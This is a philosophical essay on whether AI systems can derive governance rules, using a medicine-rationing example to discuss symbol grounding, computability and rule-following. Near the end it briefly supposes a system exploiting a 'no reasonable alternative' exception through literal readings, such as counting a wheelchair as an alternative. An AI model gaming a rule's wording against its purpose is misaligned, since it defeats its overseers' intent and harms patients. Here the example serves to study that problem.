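# Can machines derive the rules by which people are governed? Grounding, institutions and the computability of values

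## The question and the concepts it needs

A governance rule is a general directive that binds a group of people or organisations, such as a statute, a regulation, a city ordinance or a clause in a constitution. Until recently only people wrote such rules. Large language models, the AI systems behind modern chatbots, now produce text in the same form, and US agencies already use AI to write regulations, according to the legal scholar Bridget Dooling (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). It remains open whether an AI system can produce the rule itself, or only text that people must then turn into a rule. Legal philosophers have mostly debated whether AI should make law and have paid much less attention to the prior question of whether it can, as Rabanos and Spaić point out in *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026).

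### One request, five tasks

Suppose a national health regulator has just approved a new medicine for a serious muscle disease. In the first year, the manufacturer can supply enough for 2,000 of the country's 6,000 patients. In the trial, the medicine helped early-stage patients most, and about one patient in a hundred suffered liver damage. The regulator's staff give a language model the trial report and ask it to write the rule on who may receive the medicine. Within seconds, it produces a page of numbered paragraphs that restrict the medicine to adults with a confirmed diagnosis and a healthy liver, put early-stage patients first, and let patients appeal if a clinic turns them down.

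That single request contains five tasks, and a machine might be fit for some of them and unfit for others.

Someone has to find out how well the medicine works and for whom, how many patients live in each area, and whether rural clinics can run the liver test that the draft requires. Some of this is in the trial report. The rest has to come from the clinics, and nobody has written all of it down.

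Someone has to choose the aims, because trial results can't determine which to pursue. Treating early-stage patients first probably gains the most years of healthy life, treating the sickest first helps those who are worst off, and a lottery gives everybody the same chance.

Rule derivation means working out what a rule should say from facts and aims. If the aim is years of healthy life, whoever derives the rule has to decide how early is early enough, and whether the cut-off should be a test score or a doctor's judgement. They also have to foresee how people will respond, since a cut-off score gives doctors a reason to round scores in their patients' favour.

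Wording the rule is a narrower job. The drafter knows what the rule should say and looks for sentences that clinics and courts will all read the same way. For example, the drafter has to specify who confirms a "confirmed diagnosis" and whether a patient must be eighteen on the day of the application or on the day of treatment.

Finally, a body with the legal power to enact the text has to do so, and somebody has to revise it when, for example, doctors report liver damage in three patients in a hundred.

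Lawyers who advise on constitutions divide their work in a similar way. Richard Albert and Kevin Frazier, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, describe constitution-making as "a series of discrete steps" that call for varying degrees of popular participation, and argue that AI could sensibly take on some of them, with people or alone. In practice, the parts of the work overlap. The regulator's staff never told the model to maximise years of healthy life, yet a draft that puts early-stage patients first serves that aim better than the others. When the instructions leave out an aim, the draft can still serve one, and a reader who checks only the wording will miss this.

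### Three limits

Representational grounding is the connection that makes a system's internal symbols or vectors (the lists of numbers a model computes with) stand for things in the world. A model that has learned only from text may lack it. Such a model could arrange words about livers and patients without representing any liver or patient. If so, it could neither find the facts nor derive a rule that fits them. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) raises this worry for legal systems, stating that computers process symbols "without any clue on their meaning".

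Institutional coupling is the dependence of a rule's existence, content or effect on human institutions such as legislatures, courts, agencies and markets. A machine outside those institutions can write a text but cannot make it bind anyone. It also lacks the knowledge that only working institutions generate, such as what clinics do when a form is ambiguous. The lack of binding force affects enactment and revision, and the lack of knowledge also affects fact-finding and derivation. The claim about binding force rests on a formula of the philosopher John Searle, which *Governing Governance* (2017) gives as "A counts-as B in a context C". A piece of paper counts as money only because a social institution gives it that status. Likewise, the model's text would count as the eligibility rule only within a legal order whose members accept that texts adopted by this regulator bind them.

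The remaining limit is computational. A good rule serves people's values, and finding the best rule seems to require a function that scores how good any outcome is. If people's values do not form such a function, or form one that no algorithm can compute, then no machine can correctly determine the aims or derive the rule that best serves them.

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had language models draft 40 constitutions for an imagined community of AI agents, and judged that all 627 clauses made sense as law. They still call their method an assistive instrument for human lawmaking, not an autonomous one. Someone who believes in any of the three limits can accept the quality of those drafts without changing their view, because the limits concern what law depends on beyond its wording.

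### Three questions to ask of any argument

A limit is practical if more capability, data or sensors would remove it, and principled if they would not. A model that has not seen last month's reports of liver damage faces a practical limit, because the regulator can connect it to the reporting database. Writers often observe a failure in the models of their day and draw a conclusion about machines in general, but that step always needs a separate argument.

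The parity test is whether the limit binds human legislators too. The security technologist Bruce Schneier applied it in passing when he said in Raconteur's *What happens when AI writes our laws* that an AI draft might contain a mistake nobody notices, but so might a paid intern's. The test is also relevant to *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, which compares the computer's blindness to meaning with the alienation familiar from large bureaucracies, where an official may process a file without knowing what it is about. A limit that binds both sides is still a limit, but it gives no reason to prefer the human. But the scale of the errors may differ. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that AI agents in different legal roles will probably run on the same few underlying models, so their biases and errors will be correlated. While an intern's mistake spoils one bill, a model's may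 turn up in the medicine rule, the guidance to clinics and the ruling on the first appeal.

It also matters whether an argument's conclusion applies to the task at issue, which is deriving rules. The law professor Jeremy Christiansen, in The New Digest's *Congress.AI*, imagines a congressman who tells an aide to add something on a minor topic to a large bill. The aide pastes in a dozen pages of AI output, and both houses pass the bill without anyone having read those pages. Christiansen doubts that the pages are law, because law in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas is an ordinance of reason and no human reasoned about them. He is less troubled by an AI draft that Congress reasons through and approves. His argument, if it succeeds, therefore applies to enactment without review and leaves open whether a machine could have derived a good provision.

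These questions change much of the debate over machine lawmaking. Olivia Ruhil, in *Why AI Fails at Lawmaking*, an essay on her 2025 journal article, argues that AI may inform lawmaking but never substitute for it. In her view, law depends on moral judgement in context, and AI can copy the structure of law without its legitimacy. Her main example is COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to estimate the risk that defendants pose. It disproportionately rated Black defendants as high-risk because, she writes, it had inherited the biases in historical data. But human institutions made that history, so the example is weak under the parity test. Her objection that a machine cannot be accountable is harder to turn against human lawmakers, and it applies most directly to setting the aims and enacting the rule.

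Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren take the opposite position in *AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, a reply to Christiansen. They expect AI to play a large and perhaps total role in lawmaking within our lifetimes, and they want lawyers to prepare by teaching models to write good laws. They argue that an AI system is a way of setting down human reasoning, like pen and paper, and that the people who built it supplied the value judgements. Their example is a program that predicts Supreme Court decisions from features they picked themselves, including authority and emotional tone. They did make the choices in that program, but the analogy holds much less well for the medicine rule, where neither the regulator's staff nor the model's developers decided that early-stage patients should come first. The dispute is over whether a machine, unlike a pen, can contribute the content of a rule.

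### What algorithms can and cannot do

An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person or a device can carry out step by step, without judgement or luck. In 1936 Alan Turing made the idea precise with an imaginary machine that has an endless tape of cells, a head that reads or writes one cell at a time, and a finite table that fixes the next action. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations, as Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, and Turing justified each feature of the machine by what a clerk with squared paper can do. Modern programming languages can compute exactly the same functions as Turing's machine. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these functions include everything a person could compute by a fixed procedure. For the parity test, the thesis implies that an official following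 a fixed procedure cannot work out anything that no algorithm can compute. It leaves open whether people have some other way of reaching the answer.

A function is computable if some algorithm always finishes and returns the correct output for every input, however long it takes. Given the files of all 6,000 patients and a precise rule, the number who qualify is computable.

A problem, meaning an infinite family of yes-or-no questions, is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. Any finite list of questions with definite answers is decidable, because a program could contain a table of the right answers, even if nobody knows what those answers are. So it makes no sense to call one hard case about one patient undecidable, though writers outside mathematics sometimes do.

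The standard example is the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. No algorithm can do this for every program and input.

Suppose someone has written a program H that solves the halting problem. H takes the text of a program and an input, always finishes, and correctly prints "stops" or "runs for ever". A programmer can then build a second program, D, that contains H. D takes the text of any program P and runs H to determine what P does when its input is its own text. If H prints "stops", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.

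If D stops when run on its own text, then H printed "runs for ever" about that run and was wrong. If D runs for ever, then H printed "stops" and was also wrong. We assumed that H is never wrong, so no such program exists.

The proof does not depend on the computer's speed or size, or on the programmer's skill, so the limit is one of principle. Anyone can confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, but there is no general method for confirming that a program will never stop. For many particular programs, people can still prove whether they stop. Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

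A problem is intractable if it is computable but the number of steps needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the case that nobody can solve large cases exactly. Suppose the regulator is considering 100 possible conditions for the medicine (age bands, test results, earlier treatments), each of which the rule may include or leave out. There are then 2<sup>100</sup> possible rules, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer that scored a billion of them every second would need some 40 trillion years to score them all. A huge number of candidates does not by itself make a problem intractable. A pack of 52 cards has far more possible orders, but a child can sort one in minutes because sorting does not require trying each order. A problem is intractable only if no such short cut solves every large case exactly. Even then, a rule that is good but not the best may be quick to find.

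### Two meanings of "value function"

The term "value function" has two meanings, and switching between them makes arguments about machines and values go wrong.

In ethics and decision theory, a value function scores how good outcomes are. It takes a full description x of how the first year went (who got the medicine, who recovered, who was harmed, who waited) and returns a number v(x), which is higher for a better year.

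In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, a value function gives the expected future reward from a situation. For a situation s and a fixed way of choosing actions, it is

V(s) = E[r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>r<sub>3</sub> + …],

where E stands for the average over what might happen, r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub> and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Imagine a system that hands out the medicine month by month and earns one point for each patient whose condition stabilises. Its value function would put a number on "month four, 900 doses left", namely the discounted total of points it can expect from there on.

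The formula takes the rewards as given. An engineer decided that a stabilised patient is worth one point, whoever the patient is and however long the others wait, and V(s) depends on that decision. A machine might compute V(s) to any accuracy and still distribute the medicine unfairly if the rewards did not account for fairness. The claim that human values are beyond computation is about v, the function that scores outcomes, so computing V does not refute it.

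## Whether a machine's words refer to the things that rules govern

The eligibility rule for the muscle-disease medicine has to be about actual livers, doses and patients. The worry about representational grounding is that nothing a text-trained model writes is about such things. The argument goes:

1. A governance rule is about things in the world, such as patients, doses and harms.
2. A system that has learned only from text has access to nothing but symbols and the relations among them, for instance which words tend to occur together.
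3. Relations among symbols do not fix what any symbol refers to.
4. Therefore the rules that such a system writes are about nothing until people interpret them.

When the regulator's staff read the draft, they understand "liver" to refer to livers. The draft could therefore still be useful if the conclusion were true, but the model would have contributed only a string of words. Any fit between those words and real patients would have come from the people who wrote the training text and the people who read the output.

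### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, which asks how the symbols in a formal system could mean something to the system itself, when the meaning we find in them may be "parasitic" on our own understanding. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts his comparison with learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A reader who knows no Chinese can look up a word, and then the characters that define it, but finds only more characters and never learns which ones refer to a horse or a river.

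Someone who already knows enough of a language can learn other words from a dictionary, without direct contact with the things they refer to. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network, with each word linked to the words in its definition, to work out how many words a reader must already know to learn all the others. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, puts the number at about 1,000. Someone who can already pick out livers, blood and poison can learn "hepatotoxic" from a definition. Harnad holds that the first thousand words must be connected to the world through the ability to recognise and handle the things themselves, and a model that has only read text has no words connected in this way.

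The best-known modern version of the problem comes from two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and they take that intent to be about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus skilled at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, though it has never seen anything on the islands. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

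The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked for B. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send, and A takes it for a sensible reply. Later a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and begs for advice, but the octopus cannot give any. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear message.

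The story predicts that a learner with only text will eventually reveal that it doesn't understand, and this prediction has held up poorly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe that current models often answer questions about coconut catapults plausibly, so they retell the story with an octopus that A might never catch out. The intuition that its messages would still mean nothing remains. Anyone who relies on the octopus to reject machine-made rules now has to say that even a faultless draft refers to nothing, and can no longer cite silly answers as evidence.

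### Five things called grounding

Writers on this subject use "grounding" for several relations, and Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. The table applies their distinctions to the word "liver".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | The model's vector for "liver" stands for livers |
| Sensorimotor | A word and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Liver" is linked to an image of a scan |
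| Relational | A word and other words | "Liver" is linked to "organ" and "bile" |
| Communicative | What different speakers understand by a word | A doctor and a patient settle what "liver trouble" covers |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A program looks up the normal range for a liver test |

They argue that only referential grounding connects words to things in the world. An image of a liver inside a model is another representation, so something still has to make it represent livers. The same is true of a database entry or two speakers' shared understanding. A drafting tool that looks up each figure in the trial report has epistemic grounding, which protects against invented numbers, but Harnad's question still applies to the words in the report.

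Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for logical words such as "and". The meaning of such a word may consist entirely of the inferences it permits, in which case a model can learn it completely from text. The model could then learn the logical structure of the medicine rule, and the doubt would be about the rule's nouns.

### How much a learner can recover from text

Bender and Koller also held that a system with only text could not even imitate understanding reliably. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) framed this as a mathematical question. In its setup, every valid expression in a language has a value, as "2+2" has the value four, and the learner can only test whether two strings have the same value in a given context.

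This stands in for hints in ordinary text. Programmers write tests stating that two expressions are equal, and most of these tests pass. People also tend to say true things, so a sentence like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" is evidence that two descriptions refer to the same animal. The learner in this set-up has an advantage over a real model because it can get a correct answer about any pair of expressions, while a real model sees only what people happened to write.

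The learner first asks its questions and writes down a code for each expression. It then receives two codes and a context, and must determine without further questions whether the two expressions have the same value in that context.

The learner can always succeed if the language is "strongly transparent", meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. For example, to encode "2+2", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals "2+2". The first match is "4", so the code is the position of "4" in the list. "1+3" gets the same code and "2+3" a different one. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches "2+2" itself.

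The method fails when an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues use a short program that checks whether a number n is less than a hidden number M, which may be infinite. A medical version would be a language in which "this dose is permitted" is true whenever the dose just mentioned is below a limit M, which no text states and which may not exist. The learner has to encode "this dose is permitted" and "true". It asks whether they match at 10, 50 and 200 milligrams, and the answer is yes each time. The answers would be the same whether M is 201 or there is no limit, so the codes would be too. But at 300 milligrams the phrase is false in the first case and true in the second, so the learner must get one of them wrong. More questions do not help, because any finite list has a largest dose, and M could lie just above it.

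The result is sound, but it depends on a demanding standard. The learner has to stop asking questions before it knows which dose will matter, although one question about 300 milligrams would have settled the case. It must also be right about infinitely many doses. As Merrill and colleagues point out, repeated halving finds M quickly once there is a ceiling on n. For doses up to 1,000 milligrams, that takes about ten questions. They don't claim to prove anything about natural languages, though they expect those to be harder than code. Under the parity test, the theorem applies to people as well as machines, since a pharmacist who had only the same answers could not find M either, while a machine told the value of M would have no difficulty.

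The theorem also does not establish premise 3, since it concerns which expressions match, not what they refer to. A learner that has encoded every sum correctly illustrates the premise better. It knows that "2+2" goes with "4", but its codes would be the same if the strings named colours and matched in the same pairs.

### Liu's claim that no algorithm can ground symbols

*A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* (Liu, 2025) reaches a much stronger conclusion, that grounding is "non-algorithmic", so no fixed procedure could carry it out. This would limit every machine in principle, with or without cameras. The four-step proof fails, and the problems are easiest to see in its definitions.

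Liu describes a language by a set S of symbols, a function D that lists the symbols in each symbol's definition, and a set G of symbols that experience has already grounded. A symbol is "groundable" if tracing its definition, then the definitions of the words in it, and so on, turns up at least one symbol in G. This condition is very lenient. Harnad's reader needs to know nearly all the words in a definition, but under Liu's condition a definition of "hepatotoxic" that mentions "yellow" would be enough for a reader who knew only "yellow".

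The first step concerns systems in which G is empty, so by definition nothing in them is groundable. Liu uses a technique from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem to build a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not groundable", and infers that no such system can determine consistently and completely which of its sentences are groundable. This inference is wrong, because such a system can answer "no" for every sentence and always be correct.

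In the second step, G is finite but not empty, and the sentence, which I will call P, amounts to "G does not ground this sentence".

Suppose P is groundable. Then P is false, and the system proves its negation. Liu says that this contradicts the system's consistency, but a consistent system can prove the negation of a sentence as long as it doesn't also prove the sentence. Gödel's own sentence is about provability, so assuming that the system proves it does lead to a sentence that the system both proves and refutes. Assuming that P is groundable would lead to the same contradiction only if every groundable sentence had to be true, and none of the definitions requires that. For example, "Aspirin cures liver failure" is made of well-connected words and is false.

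An appendix also wrongly claims that if an algorithm can check each link between definitions, an algorithm can decide whether a chain of links connects two symbols. This is true of a finite dictionary, but the proof needs infinitely many symbols. Deciding whether a program ever stops is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for all programs, even though each step of a program's run is easy to check.

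The third step is meant to show that no general rule inside the system could do the grounding. If grounding requires a new experience, Liu argues, the symbol for that experience lies outside the system by definition, so the system cannot deduce it. This is correct, but an algorithm can still process input it could not have deduced, as a hospital program does when it files each new blood result under the patient's name. If grounding instead uses symbols already in G, the rule would have to link P to one of them. P then becomes groundable and therefore false, although the system had proved it, and Liu calls this a contradiction. But the proof concerned the links as they were before the change, so P can become false afterwards without contradicting it.

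Finally, Liu considers an outside algorithm that decides what to ground and when. According to Liu, this algorithm and the original system form a larger system whose fixed axioms and rules determine everything it will ever do, so the second step applies again. This assumes that the larger system receives no new input. If a model is connected to the regulator's liver-damage reports, what it does next depends on those reports as well as on its rules. Even a repaired proof would therefore cover only systems that receive no new input, and a legislator who had only a fixed stock of memories and learned nothing new would face the same limit.

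### Words with a history

The most direct reply to the grounding argument rejects premise 2. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence after reading it in a short and mistaken article. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Gödel proved the result.

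Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead, so his beliefs cannot make the name refer to Peano. Externalism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, holds that the name refers to Peano because of its history. Luke picked it up from people who had it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Reference can also depend on experts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches with "beech" by deferring to people who can.

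A language model's training text also has such a history. On this view, the model receives only symbols that people have used to refer to things. The medicine's name in the draft rule traces back through the trial report to a compound that somebody made, whether or not the model has access to that history.

The reply works only if the model belongs to the community of speakers, as Luke does and the ants do not. Mandelkern and Linzen offer no decisive argument that it does, but they find the usual reasons for excluding it weak. Language models are good at learning connections between words, so they could meet a requirement that speakers draw ordinary inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. A requirement that speakers intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs would exclude Luke too. A more modest requirement, that speakers intend to use a name as others use it, is harder to dismiss because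 it is unclear whether a model intends anything. But Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself refers, and a clinic applying the medicine rule needs only the words to refer.

On this account, a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it, so the reply gives only limited support to machine lawmaking. Luke refers to Peano, but the one thing he says about him is wrong. A rule-maker who knew the medicine only as well as Luke knows Peano would write a rule about the medicine, but it would probably be a bad one. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises a related difficulty: anyone who defends reference without understanding must explain what the model gains by it. To derive rules, a model needs internal states that carry correct information about patients and doses, and that information has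 to affect what the model writes.

### Grounding through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend an account that comes closer to meeting this requirement. Drawing on theories of how brain states represent things, they set two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution or learning must also have selected the state for carrying that information, much as hearts exist today because past hearts pumped blood. The second condition makes error possible, because a state whose function is to track liver damage can fail to track it.

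Language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the text. The second looks harder to meet, since in its first phase of training a model only has to predict the next piece of text. But developers then train it further on human preferences. In a simple version, judges see pairs of answers and pick the more accurate one, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This training favours internal states that help the model state facts correctly. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states are about the facts, even in a model that still makes mistakes, so a model that invents a complication rate misrepresents the medical facts.

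The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that meaning should depend on a relatively minor finishing procedure when the model was already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is separate from having meaning, since some simple organisms have meaningful internal states and a complex system might have none. They also accept the stranger consequence that if an untrained model happened by chance to have exactly the same parameters as a trained one, its states would mean nothing, because they would have no history. Both models would write the same medicine rule, so someone choosing between the drafts would have no reason to care which was grounded. Knowing whether a model is grounded in this sense is therefore not enough for a regulator to decide whether to trust its draft.

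Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, raises a more recent objection about who does the selecting, contrasting a language model with a frog that snaps at flies. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so its mistakes are corrected by the world. A language model is corrected by human raters reading text, and Cojocariu argues that its connection to the world is borrowed from them. Raters who have never seen a medicine's side effects may reward the answer that sounds right, and if they share a misconception, training will reinforce it. Cojocariu goes further and treats grounding as something that organisms achieve through lived encounters and that no test conducted in language could distinguish from great skill with words. If so, the difference could not show in the text of any rule and could not help anyone tell good drafts from bad.

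Experiments can test the narrower question of whether a model uses information about a situation. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Nanda and colleagues later found patterns in its internal activity that encoded whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. When they altered the pattern for one square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. The model was therefore using a representation of the board that it had built from text alone.

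This counts against the strongest reading of premise 2, that a system trained on text can hold only facts about words. It does not settle whether the same is true in medicine, because Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to produce such states only in limited domains. To run the corresponding experiment for the eligibility rule, researchers would have to find the state that encodes a patient's liver damage, change it, and see whether the model's decision about that patient changed accordingly.

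### Cameras and robots

Harnad thinks a language model would need a body to overcome this limit. A model that was also an autonomous robot, able to recognise and handle the things its basic words refer to, "would have a shot at it". On his account, then, the limit holds in principle for systems confined to text, but in practice for machines in general.

John Searle would have denied even that. In his Chinese room argument of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book, and neither he nor the room understands a word. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) presents the argument as applying even if the room has cameras and microphones, because they supply "just more Chinese". But the same reasoning may also rule out understanding in people, since eyes and ears deliver only electrical pulses to the brain, and no single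 pulse means "liver" by itself. For Searle to be right, whatever allows pulses to stand for things in a brain would have to be missing from every possible machine, and his argument does not show that it is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that sensors are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Its training rewarded correct matching and gave it no clear reason to track anything else. Connecting a language model to a robot is no better if a separate controller makes all the movements. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they single out newer systems that learn from images, language and movements together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help the robot bring about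 a result in the world. This partly answers the objection about borrowed grounding, since dropping a cup is a failure regardless of how a rater judges it.

It is unclear how much such robots would help with rules. Handling cups might ground "cup", but the medicine rule also includes terms for applicants, diagnoses and appeals, and a robot can't recognise an appeal just by seeing it through a camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people learn words like "democracy" and "university" largely from one another. Evaluative words such as "fair" raise further difficulties. The same post raises the possibility that a model's states do refer, but to categories unlike ours. Its state for "early-stage patient" might track how trial reports tend to describe such patients rather than how far the disease has advanced. The description and the disease stage would match in most published cases, but not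 in a clinic that writes its notes differently.

### What legislators know by testimony

Most members of a legislature that regulates the medicine will never have seen the disease under a microscope, the compound in a laboratory or a liver that it has damaged. They rely on reports, witnesses and briefings. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium. Few people have ever been near it, but what they say about it is plainly about uranium. If reference required direct contact, much of the law on nuclear materials would not refer to anything. The demand for contact with each regulated thing therefore fails the parity test as an objection to machines alone.

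Harnad replies that blind people learn a great deal about colour from the sighted, but connect what they hear to experience of their own. A legislator who has never met a patient with the muscle disease has still been ill, felt weak and waited for a doctor. The text-only model has no such experience to connect to any of its words. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that its complete dependence on human intermediaries differs substantially from the biological case. The model is therefore on a par with the legislator for any particular term in the rule, but not for the vocabulary as a whole.

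How much that difference matters depends on the task. Suppose the draft requires a monthly blood test at a hospital. Someone who has pushed a wheelchair through a hospital may see that this would be hard for patients with failing muscles. A model may also identify the problem, because patients and carers have often written about such journeys. The model is at a disadvantage when nobody has written about the difficulty, or when the written account is wrong. A legislator can then visit the ward to check, while a text-only model can only compare the account with other reports until somebody connects it to a camera or sends a person to look.

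## Whether a machine can follow and extend a rule

Suppose the regulator adds an exception to the medicine rule: late-stage patients may move up the queue if they have "no reasonable alternative". Three such patients apply. One could take an older drug, but it makes him vomit most days. Another could join an exercise programme that slows the disease a little, at a hospital four hours from her home. The third could have a treatment made from donated blood, which her religion forbids. A model might represent the drug, the exercise programme and the blood product correctly, leaving no doubt about reference, and still be unable to determine which of them counts as a reasonable alternative.

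Nobody at the regulator thought about religion when they wrote the exception, so whoever decides the third case settles a question the rule left open. Extending a rule in this way is a small-scale form of deriving one, and a system that could not do it could hardly derive whole rules.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that a rule can by itself determine how to apply it. He wrote that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule", a remark quoted in *Meaning and Rule-Following*. Saul Kripke turned the remark into a puzzle about addition in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the puzzle.

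Imagine a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits both plus and quus. If she meant quus, the correct answer is 5. The sceptic grants that her memory and arithmetic are perfect, and asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

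She could cite a general instruction she learned at school, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. She could say that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke finds three faults with this reply. First, some numbers are too long for any brain to add, so her dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions fixed meaning, 28 would be right. Third, her dispositions show only what she will answer, not what she ought to answer.

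Having a program does not settle which rule a machine is following. Like a person, a pocket calculator can only handle numbers up to a certain size, and a faulty circuit counts as a fault only because somebody has a view of what the calculator should compute. A model that learns from the regulator's first 200 decisions on reasonable alternatives has the same problem as a new employee who reads the same files, because endlessly many rules fit those 200 decisions but give different answers in the next case.

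Kripke stops looking for the missing fact and instead considers when people say that someone means plus. They say it when her answers agree with theirs often enough, and when her mistakes look like slips in adding and not like the answer "5". Critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that this condition is itself a norm, so anyone who denies that there are facts about following norms cannot rely on it. Even so, researchers can measure agreement, and the condition sets no requirement for what the adder is made of.

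### Vehicles in the park

A more ordinary version of the problem arises in law. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled meaning and, around it, a "penumbra" of debatable cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Lawyers call this feature of rules open texture. Logic cannot decide a case in the penumbra, because the deduction can start only once someone has decided whether, for example, roller skates are vehicles. Hart wrote that this decision "is not dictated" to the person who makes it, and whether it is sound seems to depend on some idea of what the law ought to be.

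Careful drafting can shrink the penumbra, but new inventions and circumstances keep adding to it. If a neighbouring country approves a gene therapy for the muscle disease next spring, the regulator will have to decide whether treatment abroad is a reasonable alternative.

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core depends on what a rule is for. One of his examples is a working army truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Another is a law against sleeping in railway stations, under which the police arrest two men. The first was waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning and had nodded off upright in his seat. The second had settled down with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Only the first man slept, yet Fuller thought a judge could fine the second and free the first without being unfaithful to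 the law. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reads Fuller as claiming that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome.

The medicine rule has a hard case like the army truck. A patient whose disease is too advanced for the medicine to help has no reasonable alternative, but a dose given to him would be wasted.

Hart and Fuller had human judges in mind. Other writers have since argued that machines face the same difficulty, or a worse one.

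### Values outside the rule

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, start from Wittgenstein:

1. Any rule in symbols is open to endless interpretations, including some that fit its words and that its authors would reject.
2. A further rule about how to interpret the first one is open to them too.
3. So values outside the rules must guide how anyone applies them.
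4. Nobody can write those values down as a final set of rules.
5. Therefore nobody can guarantee, by giving a machine rules, that it will apply them as intended.

Badea and Artus take their best example from American football. Players once invented the "flying wedge", in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged. No rule forbade it, but it was dangerous and dull to watch, so the sport banned it to protect skill and flair, which the rulebook had never mentioned. They add that people may not know they hold a value until a new tactic threatens it.

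A system trying to save doses might exploit the exception for late-stage patients in a similar way. It might count a wheelchair as a reasonable alternative because it restores some mobility. If the regulator changes the wording to "no reasonable alternative treatment", the system might propose the drug that causes vomiting. If the regulator then adds "tolerable", somebody still has to decide how much vomiting is tolerable.

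All of this applies to people as well. Badea and Artus say that the problem affects every rule, and another of their examples is tax law, where accountants look for loopholes. To single out machines, the argument would need the further premise that a machine cannot acquire the outside values, which Badea and Artus do not assert. They propose to "show, not tell", which means that designers would correct a machine's behaviour repeatedly until it had something like a good character, and would give it goals such as being trusted by particular people, who can report whether they trust it. Language models already learn partly in this way, from examples and ratings as well as written instructions. The examples are finite, so the quus problem remains and there is no guarantee that the machine has learned the intended rule, but a regulator has no such guarantee about a trainee official either.

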